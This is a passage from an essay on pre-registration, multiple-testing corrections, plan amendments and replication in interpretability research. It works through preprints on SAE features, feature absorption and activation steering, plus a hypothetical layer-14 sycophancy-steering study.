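A result in the opposite direction is harder to dismiss than a null, and researchers may feel that they have learned something important from it. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026), a preprint on Gemma 2 2B, reports such a result. Holonomy is a measure of curvature: a small reference frame carried around a loop comes back turned if the space is curved, and unturned if it is flat. Richards carried a frame around a tiny loop in the model's activation space, recorded how far it had turned, and divided this by the loop's area.

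Richards tested the prediction that curvature concentrates where the model represents meaning. The test compared loops in planes spanned by two active sparse autoencoder features with loops in planes spanned by one active and one inactive feature, at 390 points. The plan counted a difference as material if it reached 25%, or 0.223 on a logarithmic scale. A prediction was corroborated if the 95% interval lay entirely above that threshold, falsified if it lay entirely below, inconclusive if it crossed the threshold, and undefined if the data did not allow a fair comparison.

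The estimate was −0.294, with an interval from −0.440 to −0.149, so the planes with two active features had about 26% less holonomy. The evidence for a reversal is that this planned two-sided interval lies entirely below zero. The "falsified" verdict alone does not establish a reversal, because a small increase or no effect would have received the same verdict. Another of Richards's hypotheses was also falsified, even though its interval included zero.

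The size of the reversal is less certain. Richards writes that the active planes carried "materially less" holonomy, but the plan had no threshold for a decrease. Mirroring the threshold for an increase would give −0.223, which falls inside the interval, so the verdict on a material decrease would be inconclusive. A plan can avoid this gap by stating in advance how to interpret a result beyond the threshold in the opposite direction.

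Richards claims only that this instrument gave lower values for these planes, not that meaning reduces curvature. The active pairs were the most strongly active ones available, so activation strength could be the cause. The comparison planes also contained one active feature, so they were not free of meaning. In a check added after the plan was frozen, distortion in the measuring procedure accounted for about 40% of the variation in the gap between the two kinds of plane. Each of these explanations would need its own test. The automated system in *Sibyl-AutoResearch* had a similar reversal and made the first explanation the new subject of the paper.

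### A new hypothesis on fresh data

An unexpected result can become a new hypothesis to test on fresh data, which is how Modgil's second study began. In the first study, a network that predicted the flow's velocity field directly was only a comparison, but it did well on the criterion that the main network failed. Modgil labeled this result post hoc, stopped using the old test data and generated two new data sets. The plan for this stage was to abandon the idea unless the network kept its lead on both, and the network did keep its lead.

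Further exploration then ruled out the original explanation, that prediction was the cause, because networks that merely redrew the current frame did as well as those that predicted future ones. Modgil registered the new hypotheses only after this, and tested them on sealed data with newly trained networks. A claim about a training method has to be tested on new training runs as well as new data. Here, the networks from the exploratory stage would have passed the hypothesis about the training penalty on the same sealed data, with a reduction of 0.262, but the new ones failed it with 0.149.

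Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, followed a similar path after a registered measure failed badly. Their preprint offers a theory of when absorption should occur. Suppose *k* specific concepts, such as apple and pear, are active at once, each with its own component of size *α*, and every feature used costs *λ*. Representing each concept separately gives no error and costs *λk*. Using a single "fruit" feature costs *λ* plus an error of *α*²*k*. The single feature is therefore cheaper when

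*λ* > *α*²*k*/(*k* − 1).

A higher threshold should mean less absorption, so the two should be negatively correlated across families of concepts. The registered plan measured absorption as the share of a family's words that had the same strongest autoencoder feature. It required a correlation of −0.6 or lower across 50 families and treated anything above −0.3 as falsifying the prediction. The correlation was +0.41, with an interval from +0.13 to +0.62.

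The team traced much of this to family size. In a family of *K* words, any one feature has a chance of about 1/*K* of being the strongest for a given word, so the measure tends to fall as families grow. The team had also used *K* in place of *k* in the formula, and *K*/(*K* − 1) falls as *K* grows. Both quantities therefore fell with family size, which produced a positive correlation whether or not the theory holds. This diagnosis is plausible, but the team acknowledges in the appendix that it is not conclusive. Some of the checks suggest that the theory itself may not apply to real models.

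After blaming the measure for the failed test, the researchers developed a new one on discovery families, based on how closely the autoencoder's directions match the general concept compared with the specific ones. They froze the choice of families, the filters and the analysis, then applied the new measure to families they had not scored before. Without this further test, blaming the original measure could have been merely a way to rescue the hypothesis.

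| Measure | Layer | Families | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered measure | 6 | 50 | +0.41 |
| New measure, discovery | 6 | 50 | −0.681 |
| New measure, discovery | 11 | 50 | −0.933 |
| New measure, new families | 6 | 75 | −0.605 |
| New measure, new families | 11 | 41 | −0.914 |

None of 500 random regroupings of the words gave a correlation as strong as either result for the new families. This is good evidence for the new claim, but it has limits. Both stages used the same model and autoencoders, so the test covers new words but not new networks. The two layers use different versions of the measure, each chosen on the discovery data, and the preprint gives no pass mark for the final test. The result supports a claim about the geometry of the dictionary, not the original prediction about which feature responds most strongly.

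Zhang, Yuan and colleagues report the failure in their methods, limitations and appendix, but the abstract mentions only the successful measure. A reader of the abstract would not know that the theory's first registered test on a real model had given a result in the wrong direction. One more sentence in the abstract would have fixed this, and a no-rescue clause can require that sentence.

### Charging for repeated searches

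A team may need several attempts to find a better hypothesis, and each attempt raises the risk of a positive result by chance. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that accounts for these attempts. It was built for brain-imaging studies run by language models, but its rules would transfer easily to studies of model internals. A failed claim permanently keeps that verdict. The language model may then propose up to five follow-up analyses in each of three rounds. The software rejects any that change the original question, the predicted direction, the data sets or the thresholds, or that drop a variable the first analysis had adjusted for.

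Each follow-up has to meet a stricter significance level, 0.05/*M*, where

*M* = max(tests declared for the follow-up, tests declared for the original claim + hypotheses tried so far).

If the original claim involved one test and the model has tried 15 follow-ups, the significance level is 0.05/16, or about 0.003. When the search ends, the system rechecks every provisional success using the final count of tests, so early follow-ups get no advantage. Results that pass have only exploratory support until the system tests them on held-out data.

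The penalty matters because the permitted follow-ups include subgroups and related outcomes, which researchers often use to rescue a failed claim. Wei and colleagues gave a language model 215 failed claims to revise. When the model was told why each claim had failed, 70 of its 2,971 follow-ups passed on the search data, and 17% of those tested on held-out data passed again. When it was told only that the claim had failed, 49 follow-ups passed, and 7% of those passed again. Even with the penalty, most successes failed on new data. Some of these failures probably reflect small samples instead of false claims, since only 25% of the claims that had passed at the first attempt passed again, and 39 of those 65 failed the check on statistical power.

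The layer-14 team's result at layer 19 would survive such a penalty. If the answer changes on 120 of the 400 prompts there, a rise of 12 points means that 84 switched to agreement and 36 switched away. The p-value is about 0.00001, far below the 0.0016 required after testing 32 layers. The effect is therefore probably real, and the team is right to be interested in it. But choosing the best of 32 layers probably exaggerated its size, and the team has not compared it with shuffled-label directions. The paper should report that the claim about layer 14 failed, present layer 19 as an exploratory result with its corrected p-value, and leave layer 19 for the title of a study that tests it on new prompts.

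### The case for strong secondary evidence

Some statisticians think these rules can be too rigid. *The Primary Outcome Fails — What Next?* (Pocock and Stone, 2016) discusses what investigators should consider before giving up on a treatment whose trial has failed. The trial may have been too small or measured the wrong outcome, and secondary outcomes or other studies may point clearly to a benefit. A trial's other results can still be useful when one outcome has a p-value of 0.06.

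Early trials of two heart-failure drugs failed on their primary outcomes but suggested that the drugs reduced deaths, and later trials confirmed this for only one of them. The American carvedilol programme, reported in 1996, combined four trials. Two of them had exercise capacity as their primary outcome, and neither found an improvement. But across all four, 3.2% of patients on the drug died, compared with 7.8% on placebo (p < 0.001). COPERNICUS (2001), a later trial designed around mortality, found a 35% reduction in deaths. The ELITE trial (1997) compared losartan with captopril and found no difference in kidney function, its primary outcome, but fewer deaths on losartan, 4.8% against 8.7% (p = 0.035). ELITE II (2000), which was more than four times as large and made mortality the primary outcome, found no mortality benefit from losartan.

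Refusing to consider the carvedilol result would have been a mistake, since patients could have died while doctors waited for another trial. That argument is much weaker in interpretability, where a team can often write another 400 prompts and repeat the test within days. It applies mainly when the data can't be replaced, for example if the developer has withdrawn the model.

A plan can also allow in advance for a claim based on strong secondary evidence. The fallback method, which the FDA's guidance also describes, does this by reserving part of the 5% error rate for a later test, whereas simple ordered testing stops at the first failure. The layer-14 team could assign 4% to its steering claim and 1% to a separate claim that a probe at layer 14 can detect whether a user's statement is false. If the steering test passes, the team adds the 4% to the 1% and tests the probe claim at the full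 5%. If the steering test fails, the team can still test the probe claim at 1%. In either case, the chance of making any false claim is at most 5%.

Testing at the 4% level instead of the 5% level reduces power slightly, from 80% to about 77% in an ordinary test. For the layer-14 team, the 10-point floor is already harder to meet than either significance level, so the main change is that at most seven of the 199 shuffled-label directions may match the real one, instead of nine. A 1% share would have been enough for the carvedilol result on deaths but not for the losartan one, although two cases chosen with hindsight can't show that 1% is the right amount.

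The reserved share lets the team claim the secondary result even if the primary test fails. If the probe passes after steering fails, the team may write that layer 14 contains information about whether the statement is false, but it must also report in the same abstract that steering along the direction did not raise agreement as predicted.

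## Changing the plan and proving when it was fixed

A plan that reserves 1% of the error rate for a probe claim protects the layer-14 team only if they wrote it before seeing the probe's results. Readers therefore need evidence of when the team fixed the plan, along with a record of every later change.

### Hashes, commits, registries and reviewed plans

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
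|---|---|---|
| Private file hash | The published plan is the file that the team hashed | When the team hashed it, and how many other plans it hashed |
| Dated commit | The order in which the team changed its files | Whether the team altered the dates or rebuilt the history before publishing it |
| Public registry entry | The plan existed by a certain date | Whether the team had already run the experiment |
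| Plan reviewed before the data exist | Outsiders could object to the plan before seeing results | Whether the team had already tried the experiment privately |

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, so anyone who has the hash can check that the file is the original. Xu and Chen (2026) explain in *What Does a Harness Repair?* how far hashes can verify the plans for their four pre-registered studies, which concern the software around language models rather than model internals. Readers can use the hashes to confirm that the published plans are the frozen ones, but the freeze times for the first three studies appear only in a private repository. The Open Science Framework (OSF), a public registry, recorded the time for the fourth.

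A private hash also doesn't show how many plans the team wrote. A team could hash 32 plans, one for each layer, and publish only the one whose layer passed. Its chance of a false success would then be as high as in an open search of all 32 layers.

A commit is a saved version of a project's files in a version-control system. Its date comes from the researcher's computer, which can be set to any date, so the date is good evidence only once an outside site has received a copy. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, ties each plan to a commit but withholds the identifiers to keep its authors anonymous, so readers must wait for that evidence. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), which tests how well language models judge their own answers, committed its plan before collecting human data but deposited it on OSF only later. It describes this deposit as retroactive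 and "not a true pre-registration".

When researchers register a plan, a third party records the date. The registration for *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* is dated 28 October 2026, the same day the formal requests to the models began. OSF is keeping the registration private for a set period, called an embargo, so readers cannot yet check the date there. Even after the embargo ends, they will have to rely on the study's own account of whether the registration or the requests came first.

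Peer review of the plan provides an outside opinion and a record of when the plan was fixed. In a Registered Report, a journal arranges this review. *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap*, a PLOS blog post by Hilda Bastian, describes a newer service, Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviews plans for free and independently of journals. Authors book the review in advance, which is meant to cut the wait from months to days, and about three dozen journals offer to publish work that passes.

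### Running the experiment first

All four records can show that a plan existed by a certain date, but none can show that the results didn't already exist. If a clinical team started a trial early, its patients and hospital records would probably reveal this. The layer-14 team needs only 800 short answers from a public model, and it could generate them privately and then delete them. It could then register a test at layer 19, already knowing that the result would clear the 10-point floor, and publish what looks like a flawless confirmation.

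The time between the plan and the paper does little to show whether the plan came before the experiment, because honest studies can also be very quick. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026), a single-author preprint on three small language models, froze its plan on 12 November and is dated 17 November. Nothing suggests that the experiment came first, but the dates can't rule it out.

A team can largely show that it hadn't seen the results when it registered its plan by testing a model that did not exist at the time. Xu and Chen cite work by Thomas and colleagues that confirms its findings on the first eligible model released after the plan, and they call this a stronger standard than their own. In steering research, a direction from one model will not normally work in another, so the plan has to say how to build a new direction and choose its layer. This changes the claim slightly,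 because the team is then testing the method rather than one particular vector. A team that trains its own small networks, as Modgil did, can also register first and train afterwards, though readers have to trust that it didn't train others before registering.

An outside group could also write the 400 prompts, withhold them until the layer-14 team has registered its plan and code, and then run the test itself. The team could still have tried similar prompts, but it could not have adjusted its analysis to these. The team could also use a public source of random numbers, as Panossian did, to draw 400 prompts from a pool of 2,000, but this would protect less well because the team could have run the whole pool beforehand.

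An independent rerun on new prompts tests the claim again, so it matters much less when the original plan was fixed. The rerun works best if the second group also writes its own code. Xu and Chen began their studies after a search for better prompts and settings had reported a gain that held up on new questions. They later found that the software had been sending the model each question's reference answer. Replication could not reveal this because every call contained the same fault. When they deliberately planted faults, replication through the same software reproduced the distortion in 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate, although in 7 of those 9 the design itself largely determined the outcome.

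A second implementation by the same team can catch coding errors, but it does not prove when the team fixed the plan. For one test in *From Plato to Aristotle*, which compares how different networks represent the same inputs, a second program reproduced the counts in all 9,450 cells compared. In another experiment in the paper, an automated check was meant to confirm that the predictions came before the scores, but it searched an unused directory. The evidence for the order is therefore the creation times of files on the team's own machine.

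### Three repairs and their causes

A carefully dated plan may still contain a mistake. In *Patching the Protocol*, Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) classify corrections to plans by the kind of defect and by whether the team had already collected data. Their examples come from three of their own projects, none of which concerned model internals. In these projects, a language model proposed rules for scheduling, payments or task assignment, and a program checked them.

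| Project | Defect | Main repair | Data already collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | The program crashed when a test case had no feasible schedule | Redraw such cases, as the plan already required | 37 pairs of cases |
| Payments | Twenty workers each had to receive at least 3.0, but the budget was 50 | Raise the budget to 100 | None |
| Task assignment | Scoring one rule changed the data used for the next, so all rules got the same score | Copy the data before each run | None |

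They call the first defect environmental, meaning that the software fails at some boundary, usually visibly. The second is a feasibility defect, because the plan required something impossible. No rule could have passed because the payments had to total at least 60, and the team might have concluded that language models cannot design payment schemes. The third is a correctness defect, in which the program runs normally but measures the wrong thing.

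Interpretability studies have similar problems. Luo and colleagues' initial plan had a feasibility defect because it used 100 control directions per family, too few for any vector to meet their criterion. Reblitz-Richardson's attribution came out three times too large because of a correctness defect. Correctness defects are the most dangerous kind because the code runs without crashing and the numbers look plausible.

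If a team makes a repair before data collection, it only has to discard its trial run. For repairs after data collection, Chen and colleagues require what they call a verifiable non-impact claim, a check that readers can rerun to confirm that the repair does not affect the existing data. In the scheduling project, they checked that all 37 saved test cases had feasible schedules under the old code, so the new redraw rule would not have replaced any of them. The projects' rules prohibit changing any success criterion, threshold or scoring rule after data collection.

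Chen and colleagues argue that a correctness defect found after data collection generally cannot meet this standard, because the measurements were wrong from the start. They acknowledge that this is a conjecture, since they had no such case. The conjecture seems too strict for studies that save their raw outputs. If a script miscounts answers but the answers were saved, the team can recount them using the plan's definition. The greater danger is that a team will search harder for bugs after a disappointing result than after a welcome one.

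The scheme also gives no rule for choosing a replacement value. Any budget above 60 would have made the payments possible, and the team chose 100. In the task-assignment project, the team changed the number of tasks from 50 to 60 and shortened the deadlines, again by judgment. The team made these choices before it had any data, so it could not have fitted them to the results, but they could have made the problem easier or harder. Chen and colleagues call this an open problem. Their classification rests on only three repairs, which they audited themselves. They have submitted the paper to a journal, but it is not known to have passed peer review.

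### When a test stays confirmatory

The risk of changing a plan depends on what the team knows about the data, as well as on whether the data exist. If a team has collected answers but doesn't know which ones came from the steered model, changing the plan is much safer than it would be after the verdict.

| What the team knew | Example from layer 14 | Status of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot results only | The fidelity cap is below the model's own noise, so the team raises it | Confirmatory under the amended plan |
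| The test answers, but not which were steered | The grader counts "not quite" as agreement, so the team corrects it | Confirmatory if the team finishes the correction before revealing the labels |
| The result, and the change restores the written plan | The script skipped 12 of the 400 prompts, so the team adds them | Confirmatory if both versions give the same verdict; otherwise unresolved until a test on new prompts |
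| The result, and the change alters the plan | The team lowers the floor from 10 points to 3 | The original verdict stands and the new analysis is exploratory |

The first two rows follow from how error rates work. Let *K* be everything the team knew when it settled on the final rule *R*(*K*). If the claim is false, the chance of a false success is

P(false success) = E[P(*R*(*K*) succeeds | *K*)].

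If the chosen rule has at most a 5% chance of a false success for every possible *K*, the average chance over *K* is also at most 5%. A team can meet this condition by reading only unlabelled answers before it chooses the rule. If steering has no effect, swapping the labels of the two answers to any prompt changes nothing, so reading the answers doesn't reveal which rule would favor steering. This protection disappears if the labels are easy to guess, for example because steered answers are often gibberish. Once the team knows the result, it can choose a rule that is certain to succeed.

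An amendment should therefore state what the team knew as well as the date and the reason. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), which classifies studies of test questions leaking into training data, gives the date and reason for each amendment made before coding began and separately dates three later deviations. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) discloses five deviations. In one, the team chose its main sensitivity estimate after unblinding, so that estimate cannot count as confirmatory. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, the team set some penalty thresholds after seeing the data, so scores that depend on them cannot count as confirmatory either. The team also replaced a set of test items that duplicated another measure and relabelled the new version as exploratory.

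Sometimes it is best to leave an error in the plan and report it separately. The plan for *What Is This Memory Useful For?* stated that one effect equals minus half of another quantity, but the correct figure is plus half. The authors kept the original document and reported the error beside it, so readers can see the original plan and the correction.

### A negative control that supplied the answer

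Cárdenas Piepereit gave the models descriptions of 200 objects that left out the objects' names and tested whether the resulting activations already contained those names. One test measured how much more likely the correct name became when these activations replaced those in a prompt that had no useful description. The activations had to raise this probability more than several controls did, such as activations from descriptions of other objects.

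One planned negative control inserted the average input embedding of the name's own tokens. An input embedding is the vector a model first uses to represent a token, so this control gave the model the answer. Its design guaranteed that it would beat the description's activations at later layers. It was therefore a positive control, and requiring the description to beat it made little sense.

Cárdenas Piepereit noticed the problem in a trial run on six items and removed the control from the criterion before the full analysis. Removing a condition from a conjunctive criterion can only make it easier to pass, so such a change deserves close scrutiny. Here the reason was logical and did not depend on the results. Cárdenas Piepereit also reported the verdicts under the original rule, which were the same in all nine combinations of model and description type. The criterion needed only one suitable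 layer, so it could still be met where the name's embedding was less effective. The test can reasonably still count as confirmatory, although the evidence for when the change was made is internal.

In the same study, Cárdenas Piepereit made a larger change that is easier to accept. The plan was to compare two kinds of naming failure, but one group contained only 27, 5 and 6 objects in the three models. Cárdenas Piepereit replaced the comparison after seeing these numbers but before measuring any activations with the final prompts. The new test gave a mixed result, so the change did not turn a failure into a success. A third departure was an omission from the first draft, which left out a planned check on whether the groups differed in how much name information they contained. Cárdenas Piepereit restored the check in response to an internal review.

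### Two failed checks before the real data

*From Plato to Aristotle* required its measurement code to pass six known-answer checks, which run the code on artificial data with a known correct result. The code passed four. In the fifth, a fitted curve explained 0.9978 of the variance, but the plan required 0.999. In the sixth, an estimate of how many neighbors two networks share was wrong by up to 0.057, but the plan allowed an error of only 0.02.

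The team amended the plan before opening one of its main data sets. For the sixth check, it replaced an approximation with an exact calculation in the simplest cases, which addressed the cause of the error. Its change to the fifth check is harder to defend. The original check fitted the curve on one part of the data and scored it on another, but the new one used the same data for both, and the score rose to 1.000000. The original miss was tiny and the threshold may have been too strict, but the team still switched to an easier metric after a failure. The team never rebuilt the artificial data, which the amendment also called for.

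The team also ran one comparison on real data before recording the amendment, although the plan required all six checks to pass first. It lists this among its 12 deviations. The comparison used neither of the failed measurements, so its numbers are probably sound. Results that depend on the fitted curve deserve more caution, and the paper flags those that use the original scoring method.

A plan can also cause unnecessary failures by requiring too much precision. In a later experiment, two programs disagreed by at most 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the agreement check failed on a strict reading. The team accepted the result after seeing which category its decision rule had returned. Differences this small are rounding errors, but the team could have avoided a late exception by setting a small tolerance in advance.

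### A rule without exceptions

Xu and Chen's fourth study shows the drawback of a very strict rule. It examined how the mix of labels in a set of examples affects a search for better prompts. The researchers promised in the plan to commit a list of hashes covering every request before the first call in the replication stage. Instead, they generated and hashed each request just before sending it. They disclosed this before the stage began but did not classify it as a deviation.

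After reading the results, Xu and Chen learned from a review by Codex, an AI coding system, that their plan made every claim descriptive if any deviation was recorded. They accepted this, recorded the deviation and ran the analysis again. All 8,426 numerical values stayed the same, but none of the 12 claims could now count as confirmatory, including the five that had met their criteria.

By their account, the list's absence did not affect any request, answer or calculation. It only removed one way to prove that the requests had not changed. Losing all 12 claims therefore seems disproportionate, but following the rule was better than making an exception after the results were known. Panossian did make such an exception, for the three runs that timed out, and readers have to judge whether it was justified.

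A rule like Xu and Chen's also gives researchers a reason not to record small deviations. A better plan would list the claims that each kind of deviation affects. For the layer-14 team, a late hash might require a note, a faulty grader might affect only the claims based on its scores, and steering at the wrong layer would mean the team had not run the planned test.

### How often researchers keep to their plans

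Experience in other fields suggests that many deviations go unreported. Aline Claesen and colleagues compared the first 27 studies that received a pre-registration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* with their plans. According to PLOS, only 3 either had no deviations or disclosed all of them. Fourteen included unregistered analyses, and the researchers disclosed this in only 3 of them. Five left out results from registered analyses, and the researchers disclosed or explained the omission in 2 of them. Some of the other deviations were very minor or open to dispute, so the remaining 24 studies were not necessarily unreliable.

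Peter Clayson's team checked whether studies of the brain's electrical activity, which involve many data-processing choices, followed their pre-registered plans. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, the team found 385 pre-registered studies and Registered Reports, of which 92 had led to published papers. Only 15 of the 92, or 16%, fully followed their registered details. The team compared eight items, including the hypothesis, sample size, exclusions and statistical method, and on average 60% matched. Clayson does not take this as evidence of fraud and suggests that busy researchers give little priority to reporting small changes. We don't know how most of these changes affected the results.

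The two figures are not directly comparable, because studies in the psychology count got credit for disclosing their deviations, while the brain-recording count appears to measure whether the published methods matched the plan. Both show that registering a plan is weak evidence that researchers followed it.

No comparable count seems to exist for interpretability. The preprints discussed here list many changes. *Before the Word* has 18 entries in its list, including implementation details, and *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* reports eight deviations and six corrections to its code. A long list may reflect good records, and a paper that lists no changes may have had just as many. To find out, readers need the original plan, the amendments and the code. Xu and Chen have published their plans, amendments and summary reports, including both versions of the fourth study's analysis. Their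 code is still private, so readers can compare the wording of the claims with the plan but cannot yet rerun the analysis.

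## Whether pre-registration suits interpretability research

Writing a pre-registered plan and recording every change to it takes time, and researchers in other fields often fail to follow their plans. Interpretability researchers could reasonably ask whether to pre-register at all, since they can often repeat a study within days and are still working out what to look for inside a network.

### Severe tests and publishable nulls

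Supporters of pre-registration want tests that a false claim would probably fail. Höfler, Scherbaum and colleagues call such tests severe in *Means to valuable exploration* (2022). The layer-14 team's planned test is severe, but an open search through 32 layers is not. Readers can't tell from a published result which the team did, so Höfler and colleagues would accept an analysis as confirmatory only if the researchers had registered it. They admit that this rule will sometimes downgrade honest work, but think psychology needs it because exaggerated evidence has done so much harm there. In interpretability, the rule would classify most published findings as exploratory. That would be harsh if journals rejected exploratory work, but Höfler and colleagues want journals to publish more of it, clearly labelled.

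*Preregistering NLP Research* makes a more practical case. It expects a plan to add little work, and it favours Registered Reports because reviewers can catch a flaw before anyone pays for a large training run. It also suggests questions to answer in advance when a study has no precise hypothesis. Before analysing a system's errors, for example, researchers would write down which errors they expect, how they will sample the outputs and how many people will judge them. The same questions would suit feature labelling, in which a researcher reads the texts that activate a feature and decides what they have in common.

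A plan can also make a null result worth publishing. In *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026) tested whether a speech transcription model makes fewer mistakes when its prompt contains relevant names and vocabulary. The study does not concern model internals. The researchers registered four hypotheses, froze the scoring code and transcribed 19 sides of old cassette tape with and without this context. None of the hypotheses held. For one of the two models, the median change in the error rate was +0.6 percentage points, with an interval from −1.1 to +1.0.

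Cochran and colleagues had not expected this result, so they checked whether the context had reached the models. Some transcripts contained terms that could only have come from the context, which showed that it had. They also found that repeated transcriptions of the same audio differed by more than the effects they were trying to measure, so the study cannot rule out a small benefit. If steering at layer 14 raises agreement by only 3 points, that team should likewise check whether the steering reached the model and how much agreement varies between repeated runs.

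### Positive results in Registered Reports

The best-known evidence that reviewed plans change what researchers publish comes from psychology. *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

The 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. If every hypothesis in the ordinary papers had been true and every study had 80% power, only 80% would have found support. Reaching 96% requires either much higher power or selective reporting. With 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, one would expect the 44% if about half of the hypotheses were true.

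However, the comparison can't show how much of the gap the format caused, because researchers chose the format themselves and may have used it for hypotheses they doubted. They may also have used it more often for replications, since *Registered Reports* (2014) promotes the format partly because researchers otherwise have few incentives to do them. *An Excess of Positive Results* calls a reduction in publication bias or false positives "a plausible factor". O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, noted that little evidence yet existed on whether the format works, and set out to compare Registered Reports with closely matched papers. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but it can't remove differences in why researchers chose the format.

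The evidence for pre-registration without review is weaker. Maziarz reviews this evidence in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* and concludes that registration makes selective reporting harder, but that the size of the benefit depends on how strict the plan is and how the benefit is measured. Most pre-registered plans in interpretability are unreviewed, so the gap between 96% and 44% is a poor guide to what they will achieve.

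### Plans for a field that is still exploring

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the objections as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. Socart, the sceptic, points out that many projects start from a wish to understand a model rather than from a hypothesis. One study found that transfer in a multilingual model works best between languages with similar structures. Socart asks how the researchers could have known in advance that structure would matter more than, say, shared ancestry. Interpretability researchers often face this problem because they find features that nobody thought to look for.

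Zeny, who defends registration, replies that exploratory work does not have to be registered. Socart answers that if registration brings prestige, supervisors will steer students towards safe hypotheses. This is a real risk if journals or conferences treat registration as a mark of quality. They can reduce it by asking for a plan only when a paper claims to confirm something. One project can also include both exploratory and confirmatory work, as Agarwal and colleagues' study of sign errors does.

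A carefully designed plan can also test the wrong thing. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows how this could happen. Researchers usually find features by checking which ones are active when a behaviour occurs, then steer or remove the highest-ranked. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language commonly spoken in Turkey. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed this, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but their wider results agree with it. Where removing a feature had any effect, a linear probe predicted the direction of the change in only 17% to 35% of cases.

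The reason is partly mathematical. Let *F*(*x*) be the model's output when its activations are *x*, and let *x*₁ be one set of activations that the researchers observed. Choose a direction *ζ* at right angles to all the differences between observed activations, and define a second function

*G*(*x*) = *F*(*x*) + *ζ*ᵀ(*x* − *x*₁).

The added term is zero for every observed activation, so *F* and *G* get the same score on any measure based on those observations. But the two functions respond differently to steering along *ζ*. This matters in practice because activations have thousands of dimensions, and each of the study's test groups had at most eleven prompts. Most of a typical steering push therefore went in directions that the activations from those prompts did not cover.

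A team that had registered a test of the top-ranked feature would have obtained a rigorous null result about a poor candidate. Teams can avoid this by doing better discovery work before they write the plan. Guo and colleagues used the model's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in the activations. The gradients correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of the same cases. The researchers chose their candidate features on 7,063 prompts and measured the effects on 1,755 others, a split that would suit a registered test.

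Better candidates are not enough to make a good theory. *Pre-results review* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, argues that sound methodology also requires good measurement and a connection to existing knowledge. *Preregistering NLP Research* concedes that researchers in much of language processing have observed effects they can't explain, so critics could reasonably want theory first. A confirmed claim about a network may also provide little evidence about anything outside it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns scientists who find a mechanism in a model not to assume that it also operates elsewhere, such as in the system the model was trained to predict. They should treat that as a hypothesis and test it separately.

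All of this is true, but it is a weak argument against registration. A vague theory is easiest to protect when nobody has written down what would count against it. When the registered prediction from Zhang, Yuan and colleagues' absorption theory failed, they had to look for what was wrong.

### Negative results and strategic plans

Socart also argues that negative results are harder to establish than positive ones, because researchers need only one setting to show that a technique can help but must rule out every setting to show that it doesn't. Registration does not make this easier, and Socart suspects that researchers who have publicly committed to an idea will try even harder to defend it.

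How hard it is to establish a negative result depends on how broad the claim is. It would be nearly impossible to show that no direction in a model controls sycophancy. But a study with enough prompts can give good evidence against a specific claim, such as that a particular direction at layer 14 raises agreement by at least 10 points on prompts of a given kind. That null result is modest, but other teams can use it. Without a public plan, a researcher can also quietly drop or reword the claim, which is harder to detect than a biased defence of a claim they committed to publicly.

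Maziarz argues that even if every researcher wrote a perfect plan and followed it, they would still have an incentive for "pre-hacking", which means registering whichever reasonable design is most likely to give a publishable answer. Journals would still prefer novel results, and results would still depend on small design choices. For example, a drug company might compare its product with a sugar pill instead of a placebo that mimics the drug's side effects, because the drug will then look better.

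A steering team could do the same without breaking any rule, by naming random directions as its deciding control when it suspects that shuffled labels would be harder to beat. Interpretability also fits Maziarz's description of a field with fragile results, since Mahale's thousands of analyses of one small model mostly split between two opposite conclusions. Even with identical designs, 20 teams testing for an absent effect will report one false positive on average.

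Registration helps with the second problem if the plans are public, because readers can then see the other 19 attempts. It does little about strategic designs except make them visible. But interpretability researchers can deal with these designs more easily than clinicians can, because a third team can run two conflicting plans on the same public model and find out which choice caused the results to differ.

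### Replication instead of registration

Søgaard and colleagues argue that mistakes in language processing research do little harm and that others soon correct them, because the field moves quickly and researchers share their data and code. Stricter checks would prevent some false positives but also delay or discourage some true findings. They would therefore require registration only where a false positive could do serious harm, such as in medical or legal applications.

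That is a sensible way to decide where registration should be compulsory, though it covers more interpretability research than it may seem to. If a company uses a probe to detect deception in its models, for example, false confidence in the probe could be harmful. Søgaard and colleagues also suggest that studies which train very large models might need to register, because few others can afford to repeat them. Studies that train large sets of autoencoders are hard to repeat for the same reason.

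Replication works only if somebody does it and does more than rerun the original code, because a rerun on the same prompts repeats any lucky choice of layer. *Preregistering NLP Research* recommends following up a promising result with a registered replication on a new test set. This combines pre-registration with replication, and the layer-19 result in the invented example needs this kind of follow-up.

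A new model provides a harder test than new prompts, but a failure there is more ambiguous. If the counterpart of the layer-14 direction fails in another model, the claim may still be true of the original model, so the replication mainly shows how widely the claim applies.

### Reporting every reasonable analysis

A team can run all the defensible analyses instead of choosing one, and publish all the results. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis, and Maziarz lists it among the alternatives to relying on registration. The layer-14 team might combine three ways of building the direction, two token positions, three strengths and two graders, for 36 versions of its test. If agreement rises by at least 10 points in 30 of them, the result does not depend much on these choices. If it rises that much in only 4, readers should be suspicious even if the registered version is one of the 4.

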